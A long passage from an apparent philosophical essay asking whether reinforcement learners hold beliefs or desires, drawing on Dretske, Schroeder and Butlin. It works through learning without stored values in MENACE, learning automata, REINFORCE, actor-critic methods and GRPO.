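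Learning can connect an internal state to behaviour without a person designing the connection. In Dretske's main example, a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A brain state, C, occurs when the light is on. At first C has no effect on pressing, but after training it causes pressing, because it occurs when the light is on. Dretske held that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and so represents it. Since C also guides behaviour, it counts as a belief, or at least what Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, calls a "proto-belief".

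The toy robot with two detectors seems to qualify as well, since its whiteness detector gained influence over reaching because it was active when a reach succeeded. If Dretske is right, the same reinforcement that changed the weight also gave the robot a simple belief. On this theory, reinforcement is one way attitudes come to exist, so someone who says that a system was reinforced but has no attitudes must give an argument.

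The belief, though, is that something white is present, not the opinion that reaching for white things is a good idea. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that Dretske thought behaviour also requires a motivational state, which he generally called a desire. The belief alone doesn't supply the evaluation that the evaluative reading needs.

Stich's main objection makes even this less clear. The rat's state C occurs when the light is on, but also when the experimenter has closed a switch and when pressing will produce food. Dretske says that C represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he doesn't define "function" precisely enough to choose between these. Similarly, the robot's detector may represent "white thing here", "cup here" or "reaching will succeed now". The last is close to an evaluation, so the uncertainty affects the point on which the two readings disagree.

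Dennett objected that Dretske had no clear reason to insist on learning, since evolution or a designer can also connect an inner state to behaviour because of what it indicates. Without the learning requirement, thermostats would have beliefs, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dretske found that unacceptable, but this only shows that the requirement gives the answers he wanted. Lockery and Stich think Dretske identified a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology but a poor model of human belief.

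### Schroeder: desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder developed a remark of Dretske's about desire into a full theory. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) sorts naturalistic accounts by whether they treat action, pleasure or an openness to reward-based learning as essential to desire. The action account is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its usual version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.

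Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats a well-known counterexample by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. He is disposed to turn radios on but doesn't seem to want them on. His case, like that of the blue-minimizing robot, suggests that a steady tendency to produce a result isn't enough for wanting it.

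Schroeder looked to neuroscience instead. Desires usually come with actions, feelings and shifts of attention, and Schroeder argued that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is their common cause. This system produces a signal that drives learning. So Schroeder identified desire with the working of that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the source for this summary of the theory: a creature desires something when its representations of that thing make it learn by reward.

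For Schroeder, wanting food *is* being set up to learn from it. This reverses the usual explanation, that a rat learns from food because it wants food. It would then be close to a contradiction to say that a creature is reinforced but has no desires, at least if the creature represents what reinforces it.

An artificial learner is harder to classify, because its parts can run on different machines. In a robot that bins rubbish, a scorer represents whether a cup is in the bin, and an update rule uses the result to change the policy. The robot desires cups in bins if the scorer and the update rule count as parts of it, but the policy alone has no such desire. If engineers switch off learning, the desire would seem to vanish even though the robot goes on binning cups exactly as before.

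The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory sounds strange, because it implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them, being moved to do anything about them or even being able to move, as long as it learned from them in the right way. Schroeder can reply that science often discovers that familiar things, such as water, have an unfamiliar nature. But this reply works only if "desire" names a single natural kind whose nature science can discover.

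Leonard Katz makes a more damaging objection in his review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Psychologists use "reward" for whatever strengthens behaviour. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people work for or deserve, and they change their behaviour because they expect more of it. Katz argues that Schroeder conflates these senses. Learning theory describes reward in the psychologists' sense, but getting something one desires is reward in the ordinary sense, so learning theory can't show what desire is unless the two kinds of reward are the same.

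Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Schroeder, in later work with Nomy Arpaly, identified them with the wrong state. The system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects. Pober imagines a man called Homer, whose mouth waters as he unwraps a kind of chocolate bar he loved as a child, but who finds it far too sweet. Homer surely wanted the bar, but eating it produced no positive learning signal, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory he didn't. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it.

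Pober's argument from timing is harder to answer. A desire has to move someone to act before they get what they want, and the reward arrives too late to do that. In a 1992 experiment that Pober discusses, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. Their dopamine cells responded to the juice at first, but to the light after training. Pober therefore identifies a desire with the system's standing readiness to expect reward when it meets a cue.

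On Pober's revision, desire looks much more like a stored value, so a learner that stored no values would have no desires of this kind. Arpaly and Schroeder resist the revision because predictions are true or false, whereas desires are neither. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is meant to match the world, and a desire is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. The office robot's 0.53 has features of both. It is too low if the movement succeeds 60 per cent of the time, as an opinion might be, and it also helps to move the arm, as a desire might. Philosophers call states with both directions of fit "besires", but disagree about whether there are any.

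### Butlin: when a reinforcement learner is an agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Dretske but asks what makes a system an agent. Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because the image classifier AlexNet meets them and nobody would naturally call it an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when it is in an inner state that correlates with pictures of pandas.

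Butlin proposes two conditions. An agent must have learned, at least in part, to respond to different inputs with different outputs. The learning process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means it takes in information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet fails the second condition because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. The rubbish robot meets both, since it learned to drive towards cups, despite an immediate penalty of 0.1, because this led to states where it could get more reward.

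Butlin supports this with a comparison to biology. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is a heart's function, and a heart that doesn't pump has failed. Learning from reward likewise preserves actions because of what they lead to. Since the actions belong to the whole system, Butlin holds that the system has a goal, which its actions can achieve or fail to achieve.

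This makes agency depend on history. A trained robot remains an agent after engineers freeze its parameters, but a second robot that learned to copy its movements from labelled examples would not be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. Butlin accepts this result. He also holds that "swampman", an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent, at least at first. Critics may prefer to judge agency by what happens in a system just before it acts. Butlin replies that this approach struggles to distinguish AlexNet from a program that has learned to play video games by reward, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. Still, once a frozen robot's parameters and surroundings are known, its history doesn't help predict what it will do next.

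Butlin also says that the agent need not have a goal of this sort in mind, and that the account isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. So a reinforcement learner can be an agent in Butlin's sense without having opinions.

Putting the hard cases to all four accounts gives these verdicts:

| System | Dennett: useful to treat as rational? | Dretske: a learned belief? | Schroeder: a desire? | Butlin: an agent? |
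|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, trivially | No | No | No |
| Blue-minimizing robot | Only in ordinary rooms | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | To a limited extent | No | No | No |
| Habitual rat | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if food still reinforces | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | No | No | No |

On the three accounts based on learning, the rat has a better claim to be evaluating than a program that compares thousands of possible outcomes, even though the rat may not be weighing up anything. Anyone who thinks that evaluation means weighing up outcomes will find this backwards. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes roughly that view, and treats the ability to model the results of different actions as the essential property of an agent. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, recognises the difference by attributing a richer form of agency, acting for reasons, only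 to learners that use a model to search ahead.

### A working vocabulary

The four weaker senses of "evaluation" are precise enough to use, but "attitude" needs two grades. A *minimal attitude* is a state of the kind Dretske and Schroeder describe, which either got its role from reinforcement or determines what reinforces the system. The stricter grade, an *attitude* without qualification, represents some state of affairs, helps to produce behaviour, and combines with new information so that behaviour can change appropriately without further training. Abel and Ho treat this last ability as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. An *opinion* is an attitude that can be mistaken, and a *desire* is one that events can satisfy.

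Under these definitions, the claim that reward can change behaviour without opinions or desires is about attitudes in the stricter sense. Extending it to minimal attitudes is harder, but Dretske's own conditions may allow this. For example, a learner with two buttons and no sensors could become more likely to press whichever button reward has followed. It would have no inner state that indicates anything about its surroundings, so reinforcement would have nothing to turn into a belief.

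## The argument that selection is enough to change behaviour

Researchers have built or simulated many learners about as simple as the one with two buttons and no sensors. They provide the working examples that the mechanistic reading needs, and the argument they support runs as follows:

1. A system's architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect, fixes which behaviours it can produce and how its behaviour varies from one occasion to the next.
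2. Some process keeps or strengthens certain variants because of their consequences.
3. That process needs only a score, or something that does the same job. It does not need the system to hold a view about the consequences.
4. Behaviour can therefore become adapted to its surroundings with no evaluation inside the system.

The argument allows outside scores and single-use return estimates. It denies that learning requires stored values, values used in choosing, or attitudes.

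### MENACE, a learner made of matchboxes

By 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie had built a machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses. He named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, and explained how it worked in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963).

MENACE always moved first. The drawing on each box showed one position that MENACE could meet on its turn, and positions that differed only by rotation or reflection shared a box. Michie counted 287 such positions, while Chalkdust's *Menace* puts the number at 304. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the available squares.

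The operator got the opening move by taking the box for the empty board, shaking it and tilting it forwards. The beads ran down to a V-shaped partition, and the colour of the first to arrive determined the move: white for a corner, lilac for the middle of a side, gold for the centre. The operator then made a reply, found the box for the new position and did the same, leaving each used box open until the game ended.

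At the end the operator changed the contents of the open boxes. After a win, each box gained three beads of the colour it had just played. After a draw it gained one, and after a defeat it lost the bead it had played. The opening box started with four beads of each colour, and the boxes for MENACE's second, third and fourth moves with three, two and one. The same bonus therefore had a larger effect on late moves, which were more likely to have decided the game. Here are the results for one game, taking a fourth-move box with three squares to choose from:

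| Box | Chance of the move before | After a win | After a draw | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | 4 in 12 (0.33) | 7 in 15 (0.47) | 5 in 13 (0.38) | 3 in 11 (0.27) |
| Fourth move | 1 in 3 (0.33) | 4 in 6 (0.67) | 2 in 4 (0.50) | 0 in 2 (0) |

Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine*, reports that the machine lost easily at first but was drawing consistently after the twentieth game, by which time it had given up every opening except the corner. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it. This worked until the machine learned to deal with them, and Michie withdrew after losing eight games out of ten. That score slightly overstates MENACE's skill, because noughts and crosses is a draw if both sides play well and the machine could win only when Michie took risks, but it had still improved on the random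 play it started with.

The beads fix how often MENACE makes a move, but their number is not a stored value, because it can differ widely between equally good moves. Successful moves do tend to have more beads. But suppose that two opening moves always lead to a draw, so they are equally good. Each time chance picks one of them, that move gains a bead and becomes more likely to be picked again. One box might end up with about two white beads for every gold one, while a box that started out identical ends up with the reverse.

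Gardner designed an even simpler machine for hexapawn, a game played with three pawns a side on a nine-square board. It had 24 boxes, with one bead for each legal move. After a win, the operator put all the beads back and added none. After a defeat, the operator removed the bead for the machine's last move. If the machine reached an empty box, it resigned, and the operator removed the bead for its previous move. In a typical run, it was playing perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost. The machine improved only because the operator removed moves that led to defeat, since nothing strengthened the good ones.

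The operator had to notice when a game was over and who had won, and a critic could call that evaluating. But this is only an outside score, and a person need not supply it. Michie had a Pegasus 2 computer programmed to play both sides at about a game a second and apply the reinforcements itself. When both sides learned, they played at near-expert level after a few hundred games.

Michie later changed the program so that it compared each result with a weighted average of earlier results. A draw then counted as a success if the program usually lost, and as a failure if it usually won. The average is a stored value because the program keeps it from game to game as a standard for judging new results, whereas the matchboxes had learned without a stored value.

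### The two-button learner as an automaton

The learner with two buttons is even simpler than MENACE, because it is always in the same situation. Engineers call such a device a learning automaton. It stores a probability for each action, draws an action at random according to those probabilities, and adjusts them after each response. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, survey the rules for making these adjustments, including one called linear reward-inaction, which psychologists had already used to model animal learning.

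If action i brings a reward, the rule is:

pᵢ becomes pᵢ + a(1 − pᵢ)

pⱼ becomes (1 − a)pⱼ for every other action j

If there is no reward, the probabilities don't change. The step size, a, is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.2 and two buttons each start with a probability of 0.50, one rewarded press of the left button raises its probability to 0.60, and a second raises it to 0.68.

Suppose that the left button pays off 80 per cent of the time and the right button 40 per cent. At the start, the automaton presses left and gets a reward on 40 per cent of trials (0.5 × 0.8), which raises the probability of left by 0.10. It presses right and gets a reward on 20 per cent of trials, which lowers the probability of left by 0.10. On the other trials nothing changes. The average change is 0.04 − 0.02, or 0.02 in favour of the better button. In general, if p is the probability of pressing left,

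average change in p = a × p × (1 − p) × (payoff rate of left − payoff rate of right)

The difference between the two buttons' reward rates drives the learning, but the automaton neither stores the rates nor computes the difference. It presses the buttons and receives rewards at different frequencies, and the accumulated effect of many small changes in its behaviour reflects the difference.

Under this rule, an early run of luck can leave the automaton stuck on the worse button, because the changes shrink towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With a step size of 0.5, two lucky presses on the right would cut the probability of left from 0.50 to 0.125. Smaller steps make this less likely but slow the learning. Narendra and Thathachar explain that the rule is only nearly optimal, although researchers first reported that it was optimal. A small enough step brings its average performance as close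 to the best as anyone wants.

A related rule also lowers the probability of an action that fails. In its standard form, this rule guarantees only that the automaton will eventually do better than chance. The rule that ignores failures has a stronger guarantee. Someone assessing the two buttons would want to count the failures, because they carry information too, so the rule with the stronger guarantee is a poor model of careful judgement.

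Some automata don't even store probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues' survey describes the Tsetlin automaton, which is a row of states. The automaton takes one action when it is in the left half of the row and the other when it is in the right half. A reward moves it away from the middle, while a failure moves it towards the middle, and repeated failures move it across. With a long enough row, it would come very close to the best possible result on the two buttons above while storing only its position in the row.

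### REINFORCE with two actions

Matchboxes and automata need a separate entry for every situation, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the REINFORCE rule for neural networks, and for anything else whose adjustable parameters set the probabilities of its actions. For each parameter,

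change = step size × (reward − baseline) × slope of ln(probability of the action taken)

The slope measures how quickly the logarithm of that probability rises as the parameter rises. The baseline is a number the designer may subtract from the reward, and it is zero in this example.

Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and one parameter for each, the preferences H(A) and H(B). A standard formula, the softmax, turns preferences into probabilities:

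p(A) = exp H(A) / [exp H(A) + exp H(B)]

Suppose the policy takes action A. The logarithm of its probability is

ln p(A) = H(A) − ln[exp H(A) + exp H(B)]

The slope of this expression is 1 − p(A) with respect to H(A), and −p(B) with respect to H(B). Putting these slopes into the rule, with α for the step size and r for the reward, gives the update:

H(A) becomes H(A) + α × r × [1 − p(A)]

H(B) becomes H(B) − α × r × p(B)

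With equal preferences, a step size of 0.4 and a reward of 1 for action A, the first update adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.20 to H(A) and subtracts 0.20 from H(B). The second update is smaller because A is now more probable.

| | H(A) | H(B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After one rewarded choice of A | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| After a second | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.67 |

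If the policy takes action B and gets a reward of 0, nothing changes. The calculation for the rubbish robot's whiteness detector used the same rule, but with one weight per detector instead of two preferences.

Williams proved that REINFORCE updates point, on average, in a direction that increases the expected reward. With two actions this is easy to check. Let R(A) and R(B) be the average rewards for the two actions. The policy takes A with probability p(A), and H(A) then rises by α × R(A) × p(B) on average. It takes B with probability p(B), and H(A) then falls by α × R(B) × p(A). Together these give

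average change in H(A) = α × p(A) × p(B) × [R(A) − R(B)]

Apart from the factor α, the right-hand side is exactly the slope of the expected reward with respect to H(A). The formula has the same form as the one for the automaton, and Williams showed that the two-action reward-inaction rule is a special case of REINFORCE. Neither rule calculates the slope, and as Williams points out, REINFORCE algorithms don't even store the information needed to calculate it.

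The preferences are not values, although they may look like them because the policy favours the action with the higher number. A value is an estimate of return, so it can be too high or too low. According to a McGill University lecture (2023), adding 1,000 to every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged. A policy with preferences of 1,000.36 and 999.64 would still choose A 67 per cent of the time, but those numbers would be absurd as estimates of a reward that never exceeds 1. Preferences also keep growing as long as rewards keep coming, even if every reward is 1. For these reasons, the usual textbook account, repeated in the study notes *2.7 Gradient Bandits*, is that a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward".

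It is true that the policy prefers A in the sense that it chooses A more often, but this only restates the behaviour. The policy had no preference between the actions at the start, so a preference can't explain the first change. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) uses the term "value-free" for this kind of learning, which improves the policy without learning values as an intermediate step.

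### Selection among individuals that never learn

MENACE and REINFORCE change a single learner. Behaviour can also improve across a population in which no individual changes at all.

In a thought experiment, 100 robots differ only in how likely they are to reach for a cup. The probability is fixed at 0.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half. At the end of each month, a factory scraps all the robots and builds 100 more, copying each type in proportion to the number of cups it binned. Robots of the second type bin twice as many cups each, so they make up two thirds of the next batch and four fifths of the one after. The average probability of reaching rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and then 0.36, although no robot has learned anything and the factory's rule is based only on the number of cups binned.

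Engineers use a version of this method, called evolution strategies, to train neural networks. They make many copies of a network with small random changes to its parameters, run each copy through the whole task and record its total score. They then combine the copies into a new network, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and repeat the process from there. Each copy's parameters stay fixed during its run.

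Natural selection doesn't even need the count. When the moths darkened on sooty trees, nobody had to compare them or record a number. Reproduction did the work that the score does in the other cases. (Breeding dogs is a less clear example, since breeders do have opinions about dogs.)

Copying is essential, however. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* lists variation, selection and replication as the requirements for evolution, and uses companies to show what happens without replication. Companies differ, and the bad ones go bankrupt, but a successful company can't produce a copy of itself with the same skills. According to the essay, this is why the average company is little better run than it was fifty years ago. Economists may think that too harsh, but the general point is sound. Selection changes behaviour only if whatever worked persists, as beads in a box, parameters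 in a network or genes in a population.

### What the architecture contributes

Selection can only work on behaviour that occurs. In the robot factory, the average probability of reaching could never exceed 0.4 unless some robots differed from the ones they were modelled on.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) reached a similar conclusion about animals after repeating an experiment of Skinner's in which food arrived at intervals whatever the animal did. One set of activities developed just after the food, and another response appeared towards the end of the interval and lasted until the next delivery. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that psychology needs separate principles of variation, to explain where behaviour comes from before any reinforcement, and principles of reinforcement, to explain how some of it disappears.

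Michie built a great deal of his knowledge of the game into MENACE before it first played. The boxes contained no beads for illegal moves, so the machine never had to learn the rules. The four corners of an empty board shared one colour, so what MENACE learned about one corner applied to all of them. One could fairly say that Michie's judgement is part of why MENACE learned as quickly as it did. But that judgement was about which positions are equivalent, and the boxes recorded it only in their number and drawings. It gave the machine no information about which moves were good.

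Finding rare behaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose a robot must make ten correct choices in a row to earn any reward, and has a one-in-four chance of getting each choice right. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, every reward is zero, so REINFORCE without a baseline makes no changes. At one attempt per second, the first success would take about twelve days on average. With twenty choices, it would take about 35,000 years.

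A better starting point makes success much more likely. If the robot already had an 80 per cent chance of getting each choice right, it would complete all twenty about once in 87 attempts. Engineers can provide such a start by first training the robot to imitate people, or they can give smaller rewards for partial success. Evolution gives animals their starting point. So selection by reward is often the last stage in producing a behaviour, and the earlier stages explain most of it.

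The amount of variation can also change with experience. Williams describes a unit that outputs a number drawn from a bell curve, with one parameter for the curve's centre and another for its width. If a number far from the centre brings more reward than recent attempts did, the curve widens and the unit tries a broader range. If a number near the centre does, the curve narrows. The same REINFORCE rule adjusts both parameters, though an observer might say that the unit explores when it is dissatisfied and settles down once it is confident. This version does use a running average of past rewards as its baseline. Williams found that without one, the curve could narrow to a point before its centre had reached a good answer.

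None of this requires the learner to evaluate anything, but evaluation could make learning faster. A robot that could tell it was getting closer to success would not have to wait for twenty lucky choices. The argument allows for this because it concerns only what selection needs to work at all.

### Simple tasks and hard ones

All the worked examples are easy, so learning without evaluation may be possible only in children's games. Gardner tried to find a version of chess small enough for matchboxes, but even on the smallest board that allowed every kind of chess move, the game was far too complex.

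That limit comes from using one box per position. A network can respond sensibly to a position that never came up in training, because the same parameters affect its response to many positions, and Williams's theorem applies to networks of any size. But the theorem guarantees only that the average update is in a direction that increases expected reward. Williams reports that in simulations the algorithms tended to stop at solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best available. Even when they succeeded, they were generally slow, especially when a single reward arrived at the end of an episode, because the rule then spreads the credit evenly over every step.

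Natural selection is a better reply to the charge of simplicity. It has produced wings, immune systems and behaviour as intricate as a spider's web-building, although nothing in the process evaluates outcomes. But it needed an immense number of lives to do so. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates why with a hypothetical business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owners make millions of decisions over many years and then get a single yes or no, from which they can learn almost nothing about which decisions were good. Over enough businesses, good decisions would become more common among the survivors, but very slowly.

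A hard task doesn't make evaluation logically necessary, though it may make learning without evaluation too slow to be useful. How slow depends on the task, the starting point and the learning rule. Delayed reward is the main reason designers add stored values to a learning rule, but MENACE could learn despite a short delay because its operator left the boxes open until the end of the game.

A harder version of the objection concerns the behaviour that training produces. Suppose someone reverses the rules of noughts and crosses, so that three in a row loses. A person who understands the game can adapt before the next move. A trained MENACE would keep completing rows, and would improve only as defeats removed the beads for those moves. If a task changes its rules often and announces each change, a policy may need something like an attitude to do well, but blind selection could still have produced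 that policy.

### "Not needed" and "not present"

Evolution is the clearest example of a process that makes no evaluations but produces creatures that do. The same essay describes natural selection as a slow outer process that built faster learning processes inside animals. A human brain can predict events decades away and plan for them without evolution taking any part in the planning. The fact that natural selection needs no opinions therefore does not show that people have none.

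The same mistake is easier to make about machines. Even if learning does not require evaluation, it doesn't follow that a network that learned contains no evaluation. Finding an estimate of success inside a trained network also doesn't prove that the learning rule depended on it, because the rule may have produced the estimate.

The argument therefore shows that a learner can change its behaviour in response to reward without assessing outcomes, so learning from reward is not enough to prove that a particular system wants its reward. Claiming that the system has no wants or opinions also requires evidence about that system. This is easy to get for MENACE, because anyone can open the boxes and find only beads. In a network with millions of parameters, an estimate of success could be spread over thousands of them, and nobody could find it by reading the parameters one by one.

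## Whether the learning rule itself needs a value

The case for learning without values in systems larger than MENACE rests mainly on policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Bennett, Niv and Langdon called these methods "value-free" and recommended them as a minimal model of how animals learn. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) object to the name. They accept that a policy-gradient learner doesn't use values when it acts, but argue that it needs them to learn. If they are right, the mechanistic reading loses its best example beyond MENACE.

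### Where the value enters

The objection starts from the policy-gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any Markov decision process. Let J(θ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ. The theorem gives its slope:

slope of J(θ) = average of [Q(s, a) × slope of ln π(a|s; θ)]

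The average is over the states and actions that the policy produces. The second factor, which also appears in REINFORCE, gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more probable in state s. The first factor, Q(s, a), is the action value, here the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It sets the weight on that direction, so an action with a value of 8 gets four times the weight of an action with a value of 2.

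The formula has no term for how a change in policy changes which states the learner gets into. This makes the theorem useful in practice, because a robot can estimate the slope from its own experience, without a model of its surroundings.

But the robot's software doesn't normally know Q(s, a) either. REINFORCE uses the observed return, Gₜ, in its place:

change in θ = step size × Gₜ × slope of ln π(aₜ|sₜ; θ), added up over the steps of the episode

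The substitution works because Gₜ, averaged over every time the policy takes action a in state s, equals Q(s, a). Fox and Loewenstein therefore count the observed return as a representation of value. They call it "volatile" because the algorithm doesn't keep it from one episode to the next and it isn't available to the policy during action.

### Why immediate reward will not do

A simpler rule would multiply by the reward just received and ignore the return. To see what goes wrong, suppose a learner chooses between two first moves. Move A pays 1 and then nothing. Move B pays 0 and then, a step later, 10. The learner starts out equally likely to make either move, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The formula for the average change in a two-action policy then gives opposite results for the two rules:

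| Rule multiplies by | Number for A | Number for B | Average change in the preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = +0.025 |
| Return | 1 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 10) = −0.225 |

Under the first rule, the policy drifts towards A, and the learner ends up with a reward of 1 per episode instead of 10. Picking B leads to the reward of 10, but that reward arrives at the second step and can strengthen only the action taken there.

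Fox and Loewenstein note an exception for bandit problems, such as the two-button task, where each choice stands alone and the expected reward therefore equals the value. They suspect that the popularity of bandits in behavioural experiments has encouraged the mistaken idea that policy-gradient methods learn directly from immediate reward. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rely only on the two-button task. It doesn't hold for MENACE, because its operator applied the result of the game to every open box, just as REINFORCE applies the return to earlier moves.

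Animal trainers face the same difficulty, since the food comes at the end of the trick. They solve it with conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral event that regularly precedes food comes to reinforce behaviour by itself. A dog that has often heard a click before being fed will learn new behaviour that produces only the click. Skinner described how this process can link single acts into long chains, and Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) modelled it mathematically in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. Their model stores one value for each behaviour in each state and another for the state itself. After each step, both values move part of the way towards the same target, the reward in the next state plus the stored value of that state.

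With a step size of 0.5 and all values starting at zero, the model would learn about moves A and B like this:

| Times it has tried each move | Value of A | Value of the state between B and the 10 | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 8.75 | 5 |

The first try at B does not reinforce B, but it gives the in-between state a value of 5. On the second try, just reaching that state reinforces B. In a longer chain, the value spreads back the same way, one link at a time.

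Enquist and colleagues simulated a similar choice, in which an animal could take a reward of 1 at once or wait, for a small penalty, and take 5. The animal was slow to learn to wait because it first had to hit on the right sequence by chance, but eventually it usually waited. They argue that associative learning, which many researchers dismiss as mindless, can therefore produce self-control, and the simulation is good evidence for this. But the model stores values and uses them to choose, so it contains more evaluation than REINFORCE does.

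### What a critic adds

REINFORCE can solve the two-move problem without storing anything between episodes, but its updates are noisy. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 101 and action B always gives 100, with equal starting probabilities and a step size of 0.01. Taking A raises the learner's preference for A by 0.01 × 101 × 0.5, or 0.505, and taking B lowers it by 0.500. On average, the preference for A rises by 0.0025 per update, which is about two hundred times smaller than either change, so a chance run of one action can easily outweigh it.

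Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from every reward removes the problem. Taking A now raises the preference for A by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025. Taking B now brings a reward of −0.5, which lowers the preference for B and raises the preference for A by the same 0.0025, so every update equals the average one. Sutton and colleagues show that any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, though it may greatly affect the noise. They recommend the best available estimate of the state's value, which is what a critic learns. In 1999 they thought such an estimate was probably essential for rapid learning.

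A critic also lets the policy learn before an episode ends. The classic demonstration is *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). Its simulated system had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a short track. The only feedback was a −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of the track. A good controller might make thousands of pushes before that happened, and the −1 didn't show which of them caused the failure.

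One part of the system, the actor, chose the pushes. The other part, the critic, stored a prediction, p, for each combination of positions and speeds that the program distinguished. At every step the critic produced an internal signal for the actor to learn from:

internal signal = r + γ × p(now) − p(one step ago)

Suppose γ is 0.95 and a push takes the cart from a region with a prediction of −0.2 to one with a prediction of −0.6. The signal is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.2, or −0.37, so the actor becomes less likely to repeat the push even though the pole hasn't fallen. A push that took the cart from the worse region to the better one would produce a signal of 0.41. If the pole falls from the worse region, and the prediction counts as zero once the trial is over, the signal is −1 + 0.6, or −0.4. The fall has less effect than the raw score of −1 would because the critic had already predicted −0.6.

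In *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal later reran the system with and without its critic, and described the results with the critic as comparable to those of 1983. After 100 trials, the actor kept the pole up for an average of 1,578 steps alone and 131,297 with the critic.

Two other methods weaken this evidence for stored values. BOXES, which Michie developed with R. A. Chambers after MENACE, recorded how long the pole had stayed up following each push and repeated the push with the longer time. It therefore stored values and chose by them, but like the actor alone it learned only when the pole fell. Rosen and colleagues' own method had no critic, but it gave the actor a bonus whenever the system returned to a situation it had already been in during the same trial, and a larger one for a quicker return.

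| Learner | Stores a value? | Learns before the pole falls? | Average steps before failure, after about 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | No | No | 1,578 |
| BOXES | Yes | No | About 4,000 |
| Actor with critic | Yes | Yes | 131,297 |
| Actor with bonus for returning | No | Yes | Over 400,000 |

On this task, the timing of learning seems to have mattered much more than whether the learner stored a value. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983), which reports the BOXES figure, explains that a system that learns only from failures learns more slowly as it improves, because it fails less often.

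The figures should be treated with caution because the BOXES result comes from a different simulation, and Politis and Licata found an error in the original 1983 program. When they corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single time step and the system couldn't learn at all, so they lengthened the pole from 0.25 metres to 10. A typical run then passed 10,000 steps on its 28th trial. The bonus for returning depends on the designers knowing that going round in circles is a good sign when the aim is to avoid a fall. The same rule would work very badly for a robot crossing a building. A critic is more widely useful because it can learn what counts as a good sign. Sutton argued that learning from the change between successive predictions takes less storage than waiting for the final outcome, and makes better use of experience.

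### Dropping the critic from language-model training

A critic for a large language model is usually another large network, which is expensive to train. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and the training software compares each score with the group's average. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the formula:

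weight of an answer = (its reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
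| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first answer more probable and the other three less so. Plain REINFORCE would have multiplied the wrong answers' gradients by zero, so those answers would not have affected the update. Here, the effect of a reward of 1 depends on how many of the other answers are right. If three answers had been right, each would have received only +0.58, and if all four had been right, none would have had any effect.

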